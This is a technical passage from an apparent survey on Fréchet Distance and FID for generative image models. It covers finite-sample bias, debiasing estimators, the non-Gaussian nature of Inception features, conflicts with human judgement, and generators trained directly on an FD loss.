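When Carvalho and Ponti displaced the modes at random, the FD became unstable, especially when most of the modes were present. A small calculation shows how this can happen. If a generator covers six modes of a regularly spaced seven-mode ring, the FD is 95 whichever mode is missing. If the missing mode then moves outwards by 30 units and nothing else changes, the FD rises to about 291, because the real data become more spread out and their mean shifts. If it moves inwards by 30 units instead, the FD falls to about 25. The generator and the number of modes it covers are the same in all three cases.

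Some of this variation is legitimate if the aim is to measure how far mass has to move. A missing mode far from the rest is then a larger error, and the squared W2 would increase too. The FD becomes unstable only when it is used to count modes.

Carvalho and Ponti's alternative, the dendrogram distance, uses hierarchical clustering. It works as follows.

1. Treat every point in the real set as its own cluster.
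2. Find the two clusters whose nearest members are closest together, merge them, and write down the distance between those members.
3. Repeat until only one cluster is left, then sort the distances.
4. Do the same for an equally large generated set.
5. Average the absolute differences between the two sorted lists.

On a ring of narrow modes, nearly all the merges happen within modes, at tiny distances, and only the last few join one mode to another. The standard eight-mode ring has seven of these long merges, each at a distance of about 0.765. A generator that covers only four alternate modes has three, each at about 1.41. The sorted lists of merge distances differ by a total of about 5. The dendrogram distance averages this difference over all the merges, so with 2,500 points it is about 0.002, while the FD for the same generator is zero.

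The dendrogram distance depends only on the distances between points in the same set, so it is less sensitive to where the modes lie but can't detect a shift of the whole set. If a generator reproduces the ring perfectly but 10 units to the right, every merge distance is unchanged and the dendrogram distance is zero, while the FD is 100. This contradicts Carvalho and Ponti's description of their measure as guaranteed to detect differences when they exist. Stray samples can also distort the result, because a thin trail of them between two modes replaces one long merge with many short ones. The two modes can then look like one cluster even though the generator covers both.

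## How many samples does the estimate need?

The zeros in the last section came from exact means and covariances. An experimenter has only samples, and the plug-in estimate computed from them is above zero even when the generator is perfect. A few thousand points make this error negligible on the ring, but 50,000 may not be enough to rank two generators correctly on image features.

### Why a perfect generator scores above zero

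Suppose the generator copies the data distribution exactly, so the true FD is zero. Two sets of samples from that distribution will still have slightly different means and covariances, which make the estimated FD positive. As Bińkowski and colleagues point out, the estimate can never be negative, so its average over many runs must be above zero, and the amount by which it is above zero is the finite-sample bias.

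We can work out the bias by hand on the ring. Suppose we draw n real points and n generated points, both from all eight modes. Each coordinate has variance ½, so its mean over n points has variance 1/(2n), and the difference between two independent means has variance 1/n. Adding the two coordinates gives an average of 2/n for the mean part of the FD.

For the covariance part, let a and b be the differences between the two sets' variances along the two axes, and c the difference between their covariances. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, derive a general expansion of the FD for small errors in a covariance matrix. When the true variance is ½ in every direction, the leading term is

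$$\frac{a^2 + b^2 + 2c^2}{2}.$$

The squares of the first coordinates run through 1, ½, 0 and ½ twice, so their variance is 1/8. The squares of the second coordinates and the products of the two coordinates also have variance 1/8. Averaging over n points divides this by n, and comparing two independent sets doubles it, so a², b² and c² each average 1/(4n). The covariance part is therefore 1/(2n), and

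$$\text{average estimate} \approx \frac{2}{n} + \frac{1}{2n} = \frac{2.5}{n}.$$

With 100 samples on each side, the bias is 0.025, almost as large as the distance of 0.027 for a generator that loses one mode. Single estimates also vary a lot. By the same approximation, a perfect generator would score above 0.027 in about a third of runs. With 2,500 samples on each side, the bias falls to 0.001. An experimenter who built the ring knows its true mean and covariance, and using them instead of real samples halves the bias to 1.25/n.

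More samples reduce this error, but they don't help detect imperfect generators whose true distance is exactly zero. A generator that covers only four alternate modes also has an average estimate of 2.5/n. The errors in its variances and covariance differ from the full ring's, but they add up to the same total. The average score therefore can't distinguish it from a perfect generator at any of these sample sizes.

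The grid needs more samples than the ring. With centres 2 apart, the same calculation gives a bias of about 46/n, or 0.018 with 2,500 samples on each side. That is well below the 0.096 for losing a corner mode, but above the 0.007 for losing the centre mode. The bias doesn't fall to 0.007 until there are about 6,500 samples on each side.

### From 2 dimensions to 2,048

Image features have far more covariances to get wrong. Take a Gaussian in d dimensions with variance v in every direction. Suppose the reference mean and covariance are exact, and a perfect generator supplies n samples. The sample mean has d coordinates, each with an average squared error of v/n. The covariance matrix has d² entries, and their squared errors add up to v²d(d + 1)/n on average. The expansion divides that sum by 4v, so

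$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{vd}{n} + \frac{vd(d+1)}{4n} = \frac{vd(d+5)}{4n}.$$

The mean contributes slightly more than the covariance in two dimensions, but in 2,048 dimensions the covariance contributes about 500 times as much.

The total variance is vd, so the bias is a fraction (d + 5)/(4n) of it. For 50,000 samples in 2,048 dimensions, that is about 1%. In two dimensions, 170 samples give the same fraction. An error of 1% hardly matters for detecting a complete collapse, but it can matter a lot when comparing two generators with nearly equal scores. These figures are only a guide, because real features don't spread their variance evenly. If a few directions hold most of the variance, the bias is smaller.

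The bias therefore depends on the network that supplies the features. *HistoFID* (2026), a comparison of networks for tissue images, uses the same number of images for every network, normally 25,000 in each set. It also divides each score by the FD between two halves of the real images. This puts the networks on a common scale, but the ratio still depends on the number of samples. On the ring, a generator that had lost one mode would get a ratio of about 2 with 100 samples and about 28 with 2,500, because adding samples reduces the bias but not the penalty for the lost mode.

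### Why repeated measurements can mislead

Bińkowski and colleagues measured the bias on photographs by computing the FID between CIFAR-10's training and test images. The two sets presumably follow the same distribution, so the true value should be about zero. With 10,000 images from each, they got about 8.1, and the estimate was still falling as they added images. A kernel-based measure without this bias was already close to zero at 2,000 images.

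Lucic and colleagues got 5.19 for nominally the same comparison. Part of the difference may arise because Bińkowski and colleagues drew images with replacement, so the same image could appear several times, which adds sampling error. By a rough calculation, this would multiply the bias by 1.6, about the ratio of the two results. But they report that drawing without replacement gave similar results, so this explanation is uncertain.

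They repeated each measurement 100 times, and the standard deviation was always below 0.5. But the standard deviation only measures how far the estimates scatter around their own average, which is wrong here, so a small one doesn't show that 8.1 was accurate to within a point.

In high dimensions, the covariance part of the estimate adds up a huge number of squared errors. This makes the bias large, but it also keeps the scatter small, because the total barely changes from one repeat to the next even though each error is unpredictable. For a perfect generator of round Gaussian data, the bias is about 1.5 times the standard deviation in two dimensions and about 1,000 times in 2,048 dimensions. An experimenter could therefore tell from the variation between repeated runs on the ring that the estimate is unreliable, but repeated runs on image features agree closely whether or not the estimate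 is accurate.

### Fewer samples than dimensions

Unless there are more samples than dimensions, the covariance matrix is singular and some calculations fail. Lee and Kim describe a score for generated proteins that reduces each structure to 32 numbers. The calculation fails on a set of 32 structures but works on a set of 40.

The FD formula still gives a value, but that value can be absurd. Take 21 samples from a round Gaussian in 2,048 dimensions. Their covariance matrix has variances about 100 times too large in 20 directions and zero variance in the other 2,028. A perfect generator that produced these samples would score about 1.85 times the total variance of the data when compared with the exact reference. A completely collapsed generator that always produced the centre point would get a much better score, exactly the total variance, because lower FD is better.

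### Rankings in the wrong order

Bińkowski and colleagues show that the bias differs between generators, so it can affect rankings. Their first example uses one-dimensional Gaussians. The data have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reference values are exact. Generator A has the right mean, but its standard deviation is 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of generated samples. Generator B matches the data distribution exactly. The true FD is 1/n² for A and 0 for B.

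For a Gaussian generator with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average plug-in estimate is

$$\Big(1 + \frac{1}{n}\Big)\sigma^2 + 1 - 2c_n\sigma.$$

Here c_n is the average sample standard deviation divided by the true one. It is slightly below 1, roughly 1 − 1/(4n). Inserting both values of σ and subtracting B's average from A's gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\frac{1}{n^2} - \frac{1}{n} + 2(c_n - 1)\Big).$$

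This is negative for every n ≥ 2, because 1/n² is smaller than 1/n and c_n is smaller than 1. The worse generator therefore has the better average score. The true FDs are 0.0001 for A and 0 for B, but with 100 samples the average estimates are 0.01489 for A and 0.01504 for B.

A has the lower average estimate because the means and standard deviations of a narrower distribution vary less from sample to sample. This lowers A's average estimate by about 3/n², while being too narrow raises it by only about 1.5/n².

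The gap between the averages is much smaller than the standard deviation of a single estimate (about 0.016), so either generator could score better in a single comparison. More samples also put the averages in the right order. For a generator whose standard deviation is 1% too small, this takes about 250 samples. Still, the bias here favours a generator with too little variety, a fault the FD is meant to detect.

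Their second example is closer to how researchers use FID. Its samples have 2,048 coordinates and are drawn from Gaussians, with every negative value replaced by zero, which imitates Inception features fairly well. The reference is again exact.

| | Generator 1 | Generator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True FD | 1,123.0 | 1,114.8 |
| Average estimate, 50,000 samples | 1,133.7 | 1,136.2 |
| Average estimate, 100,000 samples | 1,128.0 | 1,126.4 |

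Generator 2 is closer to the data, but with 50,000 samples, the usual number for FID, Generator 1 had the better score in all 100 repeats. The standard deviations were 0.2 and 0.5, while the errors were 10.7 and 21.4. With 100,000 samples, Generator 2 had the better score in all 100 repeats. If the bias is proportional to 1/n, the ranking reverses between 65,000 and 80,000 samples.

The two true FDs are within 1% of each other, and both are far higher than any good image generator's. The example proves that a consistent reversal is possible at the usual sample size, but not that it's common.

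### No estimator is free of bias

Bińkowski and colleagues also prove that no other formula can remove the bias completely. Suppose a formula using n samples gave the right FD on average for every distribution, including a mixture that draws each sample from one Gaussian with probability α and from another with probability 1 − α. Its average result for the mixture would be a sum over the possible combinations of Gaussians that the n samples came from, weighted by their probabilities. That sum is a polynomial in α.

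The true FD isn't a polynomial in α because it contains the mixture's standard deviation. For example, if the two Gaussians share a mean and have variances 4 and 1, the standard deviation is √(1 + 3α). No polynomial equals this for every α between 0 and 1, so the calculation must be wrong on average for some of the mixtures.

The proof covers any family of distributions that includes mixtures of two Gaussians. It doesn't settle whether an unbiased estimator exists for Gaussians alone, but that case doesn't apply to image features or to points on a ring or grid, which aren't Gaussian.

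### Extrapolating to infinite samples

In reply to the proof, Chong and Forsyth (2019) point out in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* that an estimator can still have a very small bias. A polynomial can't equal the FD for every mixture, but one of high enough degree can come as close as we like.

Their method uses the way the bias shrinks as the number of generated samples, N, grows. With a fixed reference, the average estimate is the true FD plus K/N, where K depends on the generator, plus much smaller terms. If we plot the estimates against 1/N, they should lie close to a straight line, and the line's value at 1/N = 0 estimates the FD for infinitely many samples. Jayasumana and colleagues' FD∞ is this kind of estimate.

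Chong and Forsyth generated 50,000 images and computed the FID for 15 subsets, with sizes evenly spaced from 5,000 to 50,000. They fitted a line to the FID as a function of 1/N, where N is the subset size, and took its value at 1/N = 0. To check the method, they used 50,000 images to predict the FID at 100,000, and the predictions were close to the measured values. They also replaced the generator's random inputs with a Sobol sequence, which covers the input space more evenly. This reduced the scatter slightly. For example, the standard deviation of the ordinary FID for the face generator StyleGAN fell from 0.041 to 0.035.

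The simplest version needs only two sizes. Split N samples into one third and two thirds, and compute

$$2\,\mathrm{FD}_{2N/3} - \mathrm{FD}_{N/3}.$$

The two biases are K/(2N/3) and K/(N/3). Doubling the first gives 3K/N, which equals the second, so K cancels and its value isn't needed. For the averages in the 2,048-dimensional example, with sizes of 50,000 and 100,000, the formula gives 1,122.3 for Generator 1 and 1,116.6 for Generator 2. The true values are 1,123.0 and 1,114.8, so the order is now right and the errors are below 2.

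On the two-dimensional ring, the same correction makes the estimate less accurate. For a perfect generator, the corrected estimate averages about zero, but it is negative half the time, and its typical error is nearly three times that of the plain plug-in estimate. Extrapolation reduces bias but increases scatter, which is worthwhile in 2,048 dimensions because almost all the error there is bias.

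Chong and Forsyth found very different slopes K for different generators. For two GANs with the same architecture, trained separately, the ranking by FID reversed as N varied. They concluded that nobody should compare generators by FID at a fixed number of samples. That conclusion is broader than their evidence supports, because the ranking reverses only when the difference in bias exceeds the true difference between the generators.

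### Two newer estimators

Chen and colleagues showed that, in the worst case, the plug-in estimate has a bias of order d²/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of samples, while its random scatter is only of order √(d/n) once n exceeds d. They also proved that no estimator can reduce the total error below order √(d/n), and introduced two estimators that come closer to this limit.

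The first is VALE (variance-aware linear extrapolation). It fits a curve instead of a straight line, which also removes the 1/n² term of the bias, or higher-order terms if the curve has a higher degree. It gives more weight to the estimates from larger subsets because they are less noisy.

The second, relative Taylor debiasing (RTD), removes the bias by keeping errors independent. In the simpler problem of estimating the square of a mean, squaring the sample average gives a result that is too high on average, because the error is multiplied by itself. Multiplying the average of one half of the samples by the average of the other half removes this bias, because the two errors are independent.

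RTD uses some of the samples to make a rough estimate of the generated covariance. It then writes the FD as a series in the difference between the rough covariance and the true one. The nth term contains n copies of this difference, and RTD estimates each copy within a term from a separate batch of samples. Cutting off the series leaves a small bias, so the method doesn't contradict the proof that an unbiased estimator is impossible.

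The number of samples needed to keep the error at a fixed level grows as follows:

| Estimator | Worst-case bias | Samples needed | For d = 2 | For d = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | d²/n | d² | 4 | 4.2 million |
| Straight line | d³/n² | d^1.5 | 2.8 | 93,000 |
| VALE, second order | d⁴/n³ | d^1.33 | 2.5 | 26,000 |
| RTD | negligible | d | 2 | 2,048 |

These figures show that the choice of estimator makes little difference in two dimensions but a very large one in 2,048. They leave out constant factors, so they can't be used to calculate how many images to generate.

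In a test on round Gaussians in 5,000 dimensions, the true FD was 5 and each estimator had 100,000 samples. The plug-in estimate averaged 37.9, with a standard deviation of only 0.014. The straight-line fit overcorrected to −9.1, although an FD cannot be negative. A second-order fit gave 6.9, and RTD gave 4.9.

The theory assumes that the features are Gaussian and that the reference mean and covariance are known exactly. Inception features aren't exactly Gaussian. The second assumption is reasonable when the reference is a very large training set, but not when the reference is small. In the CIFAR-10 comparison with 10,000 test images, roughly half of the bias comes from the reference and would remain however many images a generator produced.

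### Results on ImageNet

Chen and colleagues therefore also tested the estimators on real features. They took seven ImageNet generators, including GANs, diffusion models and autoregressive models (which build an image in successive steps), and produced 550,000 images with each. Since nobody knows the true FIDs, they used RTD estimates from 300,000 images as stand-ins, and measured how far estimates from smaller, separate sets were from them. The average errors on Inception features were:

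| Images | Plug-in | Straight line | VALE, second order | RTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.588 | 0.211 | 0.137 | 101.592 |
| 20,000 | 1.724 | 0.159 | 0.107 | 0.490 |
| 30,000 | 1.107 | 0.144 | 0.108 | 0.149 |
| 50,000 | 0.629 | 0.135 | 0.105 | 0.079 |

At 50,000 images, the straight-line fit removes most of the plug-in estimate's error, and the newer methods add a much smaller improvement. RTD is the most accurate at that size but breaks down at 10,000 images, where it computes its rough covariance from only about 6,000 samples in 2,048 dimensions. Second-order VALE is about as accurate with 10,000 images as the straight-line fit is with 50,000. Chen and colleagues recommend RTD for the usual 50,000 images and second-order VALE when samples are scarce.

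Judging RTD against a stand-in that RTD produced could favour it, but RTD also had the smallest error at 50,000 images when the stand-ins came from the straight line or the plug-in estimate. The results were closer on features from two other networks, with VALE slightly better on one and RTD on the other. Chen and colleagues tuned VALE's settings on other images from the same seven generators, so it may do slightly worse on new generators.

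The plug-in errors are also relevant to Chong and Forsyth's advice because they varied little across the seven generators. At 50,000 images, they had a mean of 0.629 and a standard deviation of 0.027. Since the plug-in estimate overstated every FID by nearly the same amount, comparing the generators at the same sample size would rarely rank them in the wrong order unless their FIDs were almost tied.

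The diffusion model with the best published FID on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, 0.97, has an RTD estimate of 0.33 from 300,000 images. If the two evaluations otherwise match, about two thirds of its published FID is sampling error.

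## Do the same failures appear on image features?

Better estimators reduce sampling error, but they can't detect a flawed generator whose true FD is zero. Such generators exist on image features, as they do on the ring and grid, though they are very unlikely to arise by accident. Most documented failures of FID on images come from the Inception network or the choice of reference photographs.

### The features are not Gaussian

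If the features of real and generated images were both Gaussian, a true FD of zero would mean that the features' distributions were identical. Inception features aren't Gaussian. Each one is an average of values that the network has clipped at zero, so it is never negative, and its histogram has a spike near zero.

*Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features* tested whether each of the 2,048 features follows a Gaussian distribution on the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. It used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the data's cumulative distribution and a Gaussian's. The test rejected a Gaussian distribution at the 1% level for every feature, and for every feature of three other ImageNet classifiers.

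With 50,000 images, a gap of only 0.7 percentage points is enough to fail this test, so a failure doesn't show that the departure from a Gaussian is large. Exact zeros alone can cause a failure. Bińkowski and colleagues gave 2% as the typical share of images for which a feature is exactly zero. At that share, the feature's cumulative distribution jumps by 2 points at zero. A Gaussian's has no jump, so it must be off by at least 1 point there.

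Jayasumana and colleagues tested all the features jointly, on 30,000 photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset. Three standard tests of multivariate normality gave p-values of virtually zero. They also argued that the features must form at least 1,000 clusters, because the network's last layer sorts them into 1,000 classes with a linear rule, and they showed a two-dimensional t-SNE map of the features with visible clumps. This suggests that the features form clusters but does not prove it, because a linear rule can also divide a single cloud of points, and t-SNE tends to exaggerate clusters.

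Lee and Lee (2021), in *TREND*, call the Gaussian assumption oversimplified and fit a more flexible distribution, the truncated generalized normal. But FID isn't necessarily wrong because the features fail a normality test. Generated images go through the same network as real ones, so their features are also non-negative, with a similar spike near zero. If the generated features were a shifted and stretched copy of the real ones, the FD would equal the squared W2 whatever the shape of their distribution. The tests show that FID could miss some differences between generated and real features, but not that actual generators produce such differences.

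### Is an accidental zero likely?

A generator has to match about 2.1 million numbers to score zero on Inception features, compared with five on the ring.

Missing classes show how much stricter it is. Let class i make up a share p_i of the real images and have the mean feature vector μ_i. Suppose a generator reproduces every class perfectly, but in shares q_i. Its overall mean is right only if

$$\sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,\mu_i = 0.$$

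In the plane, matching the mean gives two equations, which the shares of the ring's eight modes can satisfy in many ways. In feature space there are 2,048 equations but only ten unknown shares for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. Unless the class means happen to line up in a special way, the only solution is q_i = p_i for every class. A generator that drops a class therefore gets the mean wrong, unless it also distorts the remaining classes in a way that exactly compensates.

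A generator that produces only a few different images can't score zero either. If the real features vary in all 2,048 directions, matching their covariance takes at least 2,049 different feature vectors, compared with three in the plane. But 2,049 images is still very little variety compared with the 1.28 million in ImageNet's training set.

Chen's experiment supports the argument about classes. It compared 200 real CIFAR-10 images with 200 others that lacked two of the ten classes, using Inception features reduced to 128 dimensions. At the 5% significance level, FID detected the difference in 93% of trials, more than any of the seven other measures in the table. When half of Tiny-ImageNet's 200 classes were missing, FID detected the difference in 94% of trials, again the most. These results are unlikely to reflect a bias towards FID, because Chen's paper proposes a rival measure, ZID, which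 detected the differences in 85% and 80% of trials.

The stricter requirement makes accidental zeros unlikely, but FID still can't detect differences that leave the mean and covariance unchanged. Chen also constructed a set of feature vectors with two humps and the same mean and covariance as real CIFAR-10 features. With 25,000 vectors on each side, its FID was 2.00, compared with 1.99 between two sets of real images. ZID, which is based on similarities between pairs of points, distinguished the two-humped set from real features in all 20 trials, with only 2,000 vectors on each side.

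### Noise that scores better than photographs

Feature vectors built by hand may not correspond to any image, so Chen also looked for actual images whose features match the mean and covariance. Chen started with 512 images of random noise, 64 by 64 pixels each, and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to bring the mean and covariance of their Inception features closer to those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The resulting images still look like noise. Their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for 512 real photographs outside the reference set. A repeat with CIFAR-10 gave 31.1 for the adjusted noise and 76.0 for real images.

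The comparison favors the noise, because Chen fitted it to the same reference images that were used to score it, including their random peculiarities. The photographs had no such advantage, and with 512 images in 2,048 dimensions, nearly all of their 58.6 is sampling error. The advantage can be large. In another of Chen's experiments, random draws from a Gaussian fitted to the reference features had an FID of 1.16, against 2.52 for fresh real images, and the ratio was also close to one half on another dataset and another network. The noise experiment therefore shows that images with no recognizable content can come close enough to the true distribution's mean and covariance to get an excellent score, but not that they can match them better than photographs do.

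It also shows the limits of the argument that matching 2.1 million means and covariances is a strict requirement. This is true for a generator trained for some other objective. But the 512 images have about 6.3 million adjustable pixel values between them, three times the number of statistics to match, so optimizing the pixels directly for the mean and covariance leaves plenty of freedom to match both.

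The failure here comes from the two-moment summary, not the features. ZID, computed on the same Inception features, was 17.2 for the noise and 0.86 for the held-out photographs (higher means further from the reference). The Kernel Inception Distance (KID), an MMD that Bińkowski and colleagues introduced for Inception features, was essentially zero for both sets. Its usual kernel is a cubic polynomial, so it compares moments only up to the third order.

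### When people disagree with FID

The best-known conflict between FID and human raters arose without anyone trying to lower FID. Jayasumana and colleagues used Muse, which generates an image from a text prompt and refines it over several rounds. They compared the full process, with 24 rounds at low resolution and 8 at high resolution, with a version that stopped after 20 and 3 rounds respectively. For each of 1,633 prompts, three raters saw an image from each version, made from the same random seed, and chose the better-looking one or said they had no preference.

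| Version | Preferred by most raters | FID | FID∞ | KID | CMMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full process | 92.5% | 21.40 | 20.16 | 0.0105 | 0.721 |
| Stopped early | 6.9% | 18.42 | 17.19 | 0.0080 | 0.951 |

Lower is better for all four distances. FID∞ corrects for finite-sample bias, so sampling error doesn't explain the conflict. CMMD, proposed by Jayasumana and colleagues, is an MMD with a Gaussian kernel, computed on the features of CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images.

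The raters' verdict is clear, but the test has two weaknesses. The distances were computed on images generated from COCO captions, while the raters judged images generated from other prompts. The raters also judged only the quality of individual images. A set of worse-looking images could still be closer to COCO in its mix of content, which would lower its FID.

Muse generates an image as a grid of codes, called tokens, which a decoder turns into pixels. In a second experiment, Jayasumana and colleagues replaced each token with a random one with probability 0.2 and decoded the result. The images were visibly worse, but their FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02, while CMMD worsened from 0.721 to 1.190. When they distorted real COCO photographs in the same way and compared them with the clean originals, FID again improved over the first few levels of distortion. A better match in content can't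 explain this improvement, because the photographs had the right content from the start.

Heusel and colleagues had found that FID rises steadily with noise and blur. Their finding is compatible with the random-token result, because noise and blur act directly on pixels, while random tokens produce errors that still look locally like parts of an image.

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, ran a much larger study of human judgement. They tested 41 generators, trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, FFHQ faces or bedrooms, with at least 25 people per generator. Each participant practised on 40 images with feedback, then judged whether each of 200 more was real or fake. Half of those 200 were real. The 1,036 participants gave over 207,000 answers. A generator's score was the share of images that people misjudged, so 50% would mean that they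 could only guess.

On ImageNet, people misjudged 15% to 21% of images in the tests of the three GANs, and 25% to 33% in the tests of the six diffusion models. So every diffusion model was more convincing than every GAN, but the GANs often had better FIDs. Diffusion models were also the most convincing on CIFAR-10 and bedrooms, and about as convincing as GANs on faces. Outside CIFAR-10, no common measure based on Inception features correlated strongly with the human results.

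People judged only realism, so the GANs' good FIDs might have reflected greater variety. Stein and colleagues checked this by scoring the variety within each ImageNet class. GigaGAN, a GAN, had a better FID than most of the diffusion models even though its variety was much further from that of the real images. The researchers also ruled out that people were mistaking unusual but realistic images for fakes.

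### Changing the network and changing the distance

Two substitutions help to find the cause of such conflicts. Using a different distance on the same Inception features tests whether the two-moment summary causes them, and computing the FD on features from a different network tests whether the Inception features do.

Stein and colleagues changed both the distance and the network. For any given network, the FD, its bias-corrected version and the kernel distance ranked the generators in nearly the same order. The choice of network mattered much more. With DINOv2, a network trained without labels on 142 million images, the FD agreed much better with the human results and no longer ranked diffusion models too low. They concluded that comparing only two moments is not a problem in practice and recommended keeping the FD but replacing Inception.

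The evidence is strong about the network but weaker about the two moments. The kernel distance in the comparison uses a cubic polynomial, so it depends largely on the same moments, and it also failed to detect Chen's noise. Inception features failed the normality tests, and so did CLIP features when Jayasumana and colleagues tested them. These results contradict Stein and colleagues' suggestion that the FD might work well because features are approximately Gaussian. It is safer to conclude that errors outside the mean and covariance seldom change the ranking of ordinary generators, which are not built to match moments.

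The Muse results also suggest that the two-moment summary wasn't the cause of the wrong ranking, since KID ranked the two versions in the same wrong order as FID. But Jayasumana and colleagues changed both the network and the distance to get CMMD and didn't report an FD on CLIP features, so we can't tell from their table whether replacing the network alone would have corrected the ranking.

One problem with Inception is that its training categories don't include human faces. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs*, Yang, Yang and colleagues mapped the parts of face photographs that affect the FD most. With Inception and similar networks, these were often objects such as hats, microphones and sunglasses.

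This makes it possible to improve FID without changing the generator. Yang and colleagues selected a subset of StyleGAN2 faces in which Inception predicted each ImageNet category about as often as it did for real faces. The FID fell from 2.81 to 2.65. On CLIP, SwAV and ConvNeXt features, the FD of the selected images was no better than that of a random set. The drop in FID is small, but differences between recent methods on this dataset are often small too.

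Inception features can also be too sensitive to invisible changes. *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features* altered images to push their mean features away from the original values. The results looked identical to the originals, but the FID changed drastically.

Every replacement network has its own biases. Stein and colleagues noted that the FD on DINOv2 features depends more on realism than on variety. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026), which reports this FD and CMMD beside FID, notes that one of the image models it tests works in a space built from DINOv2 features, so a DINOv2 score isn't an independent check on that model. The paper's sampling method got the best DINOv2 FD in all nine settings. On COCO with that image model, however, the method's CMMD was 0.602, worse than the standard sampler's 0.559.

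### The reference photographs matter too

Some conflicts remain after both substitutions. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image diffusion model, and increased the sampling steps from 15 to 50. More steps generally raised the images' scores on ImageReward, a model trained to predict which images people prefer. FID also improved on two datasets of faces, but it got worse on three varied datasets, COCO, ImageNet and Flickr30K. The difference between datasets persisted when Lee and Pak replaced FID with KID, and when they replaced Inception with DINOv2.

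They related the difference to how tightly the real features cluster. This density explained 71% of the variation between datasets in how FID changed with more steps. But with only six datasets, the result may mostly reflect the contrast between faces and everything else. For example, MJHQ-30K, the sixth dataset, has an intermediate trend but a lower density than COCO or ImageNet.

Lee and Kim used their directional split of the FD to find out what drives the trend on COCO. Averaging the products of the movements x − T(x) under the optimal map T gives a matrix M, and any direction w of length 1 has its own share of the FD:

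$$M = \mathbb{E}\big[(x - T(x))(x - T(x))^{\mathsf T}\big], \qquad \mathrm{FD}(w) = w^{\mathsf T} M\, w.$$

The directions with the largest shares are the leading eigenvectors of M. With 50 sampling steps, Stable Diffusion's FID on COCO was 14.6. The leading direction accounted for 24.0% of this, and the next two for 3.8% and 2.5%. If all 2,048 directions contributed equally, each would account for 0.05%.

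To describe the leading direction, Lee and Kim wrote 24 pairs of opposite descriptions, such as a single clean subject and a cluttered scene. For each pair, they used CLIP to find the COCO photographs that best fitted each description, and took the difference between the two groups' mean Inception features. The leading direction mainly reflected how simple the composition is. The generated images tended to show one subject on a plain background, while COCO's photographs are busier. This description is approximate, since the best combination of the feature differences had a cosine similarity of 0.74 with the direction. On DINOv2 features, the leading direction had a similar meaning and accounted for 14.0% of the FD, but the cosine similarity was lower, at 0.41.

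Lee and Kim then followed each direction as the number of steps increased. About two thirds of the rise in FID came from the leading direction, because the generated images became even simpler. The next two directions contributed 3% and 2%. The distance fell over roughly the last 1,600 directions, but by less than it rose elsewhere. These shares come from eight settings of one model. Lee and Kim had also chosen the leading direction for its large share at 50 steps, which could exaggerate its role.

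This is almost the opposite of what happens on the ring, where the FD misses a serious difference. Here it detects a real difference in content, and the mistake is to read the result as a measure of image quality. The same tendency might help explain why random tokens improved Muse's FID, if they made its images look busier. That is only a guess, and it wouldn't explain the improvement for distorted COCO photographs.

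A worse FID can also correctly indicate that images have lost variety, even if they look better. ImageReward scores each image separately, so it can't penalize a lack of variety. Chen measured variety by recall in a diffusion model, DiT-XL/2. Raising the guidance scale from 1 to 8 reduced recall from 0.75 to 0.025. FID was best at a scale of 2 and got worse as variety fell further.

### Training a generator to lower the FD

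An optimizer produced Chen's noise by targeting the mean and covariance, and some researchers now train generators on the same target. This used to be difficult because estimating the FD takes thousands of images, but a training step can handle only a few. Marshall, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss*, keep a queue of features from the latest 5,000 generated images. Each training step adds the features of 48 new images, removes those of the 48 oldest, and computes the FD between the whole queue and the real data. It then adjusts the generator through only 16 of the new images.

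*AdvFD* shows how optimizing an FD can go wrong on natural images. In one test, an optimizer learned a single noise pattern to add to all of a fixed generator's images, solely to lower the FID. The noise was plainly visible, but it reduced the FID from 3.31 to 2.56. In a second test, the generator was trained to reduce an FD on Inception features. Between 50,000 and 75,000 training steps, that FD fell by 29.4%, while the FD on CLIP features rose by 8.5%.

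In the second test, computing the FD on another network's features revealed the problem, so the choice of features was at least part of the cause. With Chen's noise, comparing the same features in a different way was enough to reveal it. Someone who suspects that a generator has exploited FID therefore needs to try both a different network and a different distance.

As a remedy, *AdvFD* adds a changing set of features from a network that trains alongside the generator. The network learns to increase the FD, while the generator learns to reduce it. The network could raise the FD without revealing anything new by multiplying all its features by a constant, so the method rescales them at every step to give the real images a variance of about 1 in every direction. The paper reports cleaner images and lower FDs, including when the FD is computed with networks not used in training.

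Training on the FD can still be worthwhile, and Marshall and colleagues give the best evidence because they judged it by something other than an FD. They generated medical scans with tumours in known places, used them to train a second program to outline tumours, and tested that program on real scans. The scores below measure how well its outlines overlapped with the true ones on two sets of liver scans, where 100 is perfect:

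| Features for the FD | LiTS dataset | MCT dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None (no training on the FD) | 46.9 | 60.9 |
| Inception-v3 | 44.5 | 55.8 |
| RadInceptionV3 (medical scans) | 47.2 | 52.4 |
| BiomedCLIP (biomedical images and text) | 47.7 | 62.9 |
| MedDINOv3 (abdominal CT scans) | 52.3 | 64.5 |

Training on the FD of Inception features gave worse results than not training on an FD, while using features from the network trained on abdominal scans gave clear gains. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the paper selected the best network using the same scores it reported. On brain scans, the improvement was smaller, and rotating, flipping and distorting the real scans gave better overlap than adding synthetic ones.

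On the LiTS dataset, Marshall and colleagues also tried matching only the mean or only the covariance of the MedDINOv3 features. The score was 27.3 with the mean alone and 41.7 with the covariance alone, both below the 46.9 without training on the FD. The gain to 52.3 therefore depended on matching both.

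## Which measures catch what it misses on the same small examples?

The standard eight-mode ring is useful for comparing the FD with other measures because anyone can work out the right answer by hand. Three faulty generators all have an FD of exactly zero on the ring because they match its mean and covariance. The first covers only four alternate modes. The second draws every point from a single broad Gaussian with the ring's mean and covariance. The third covers all eight modes but sends 90% of its samples to four alternate modes and 10% to the other four.

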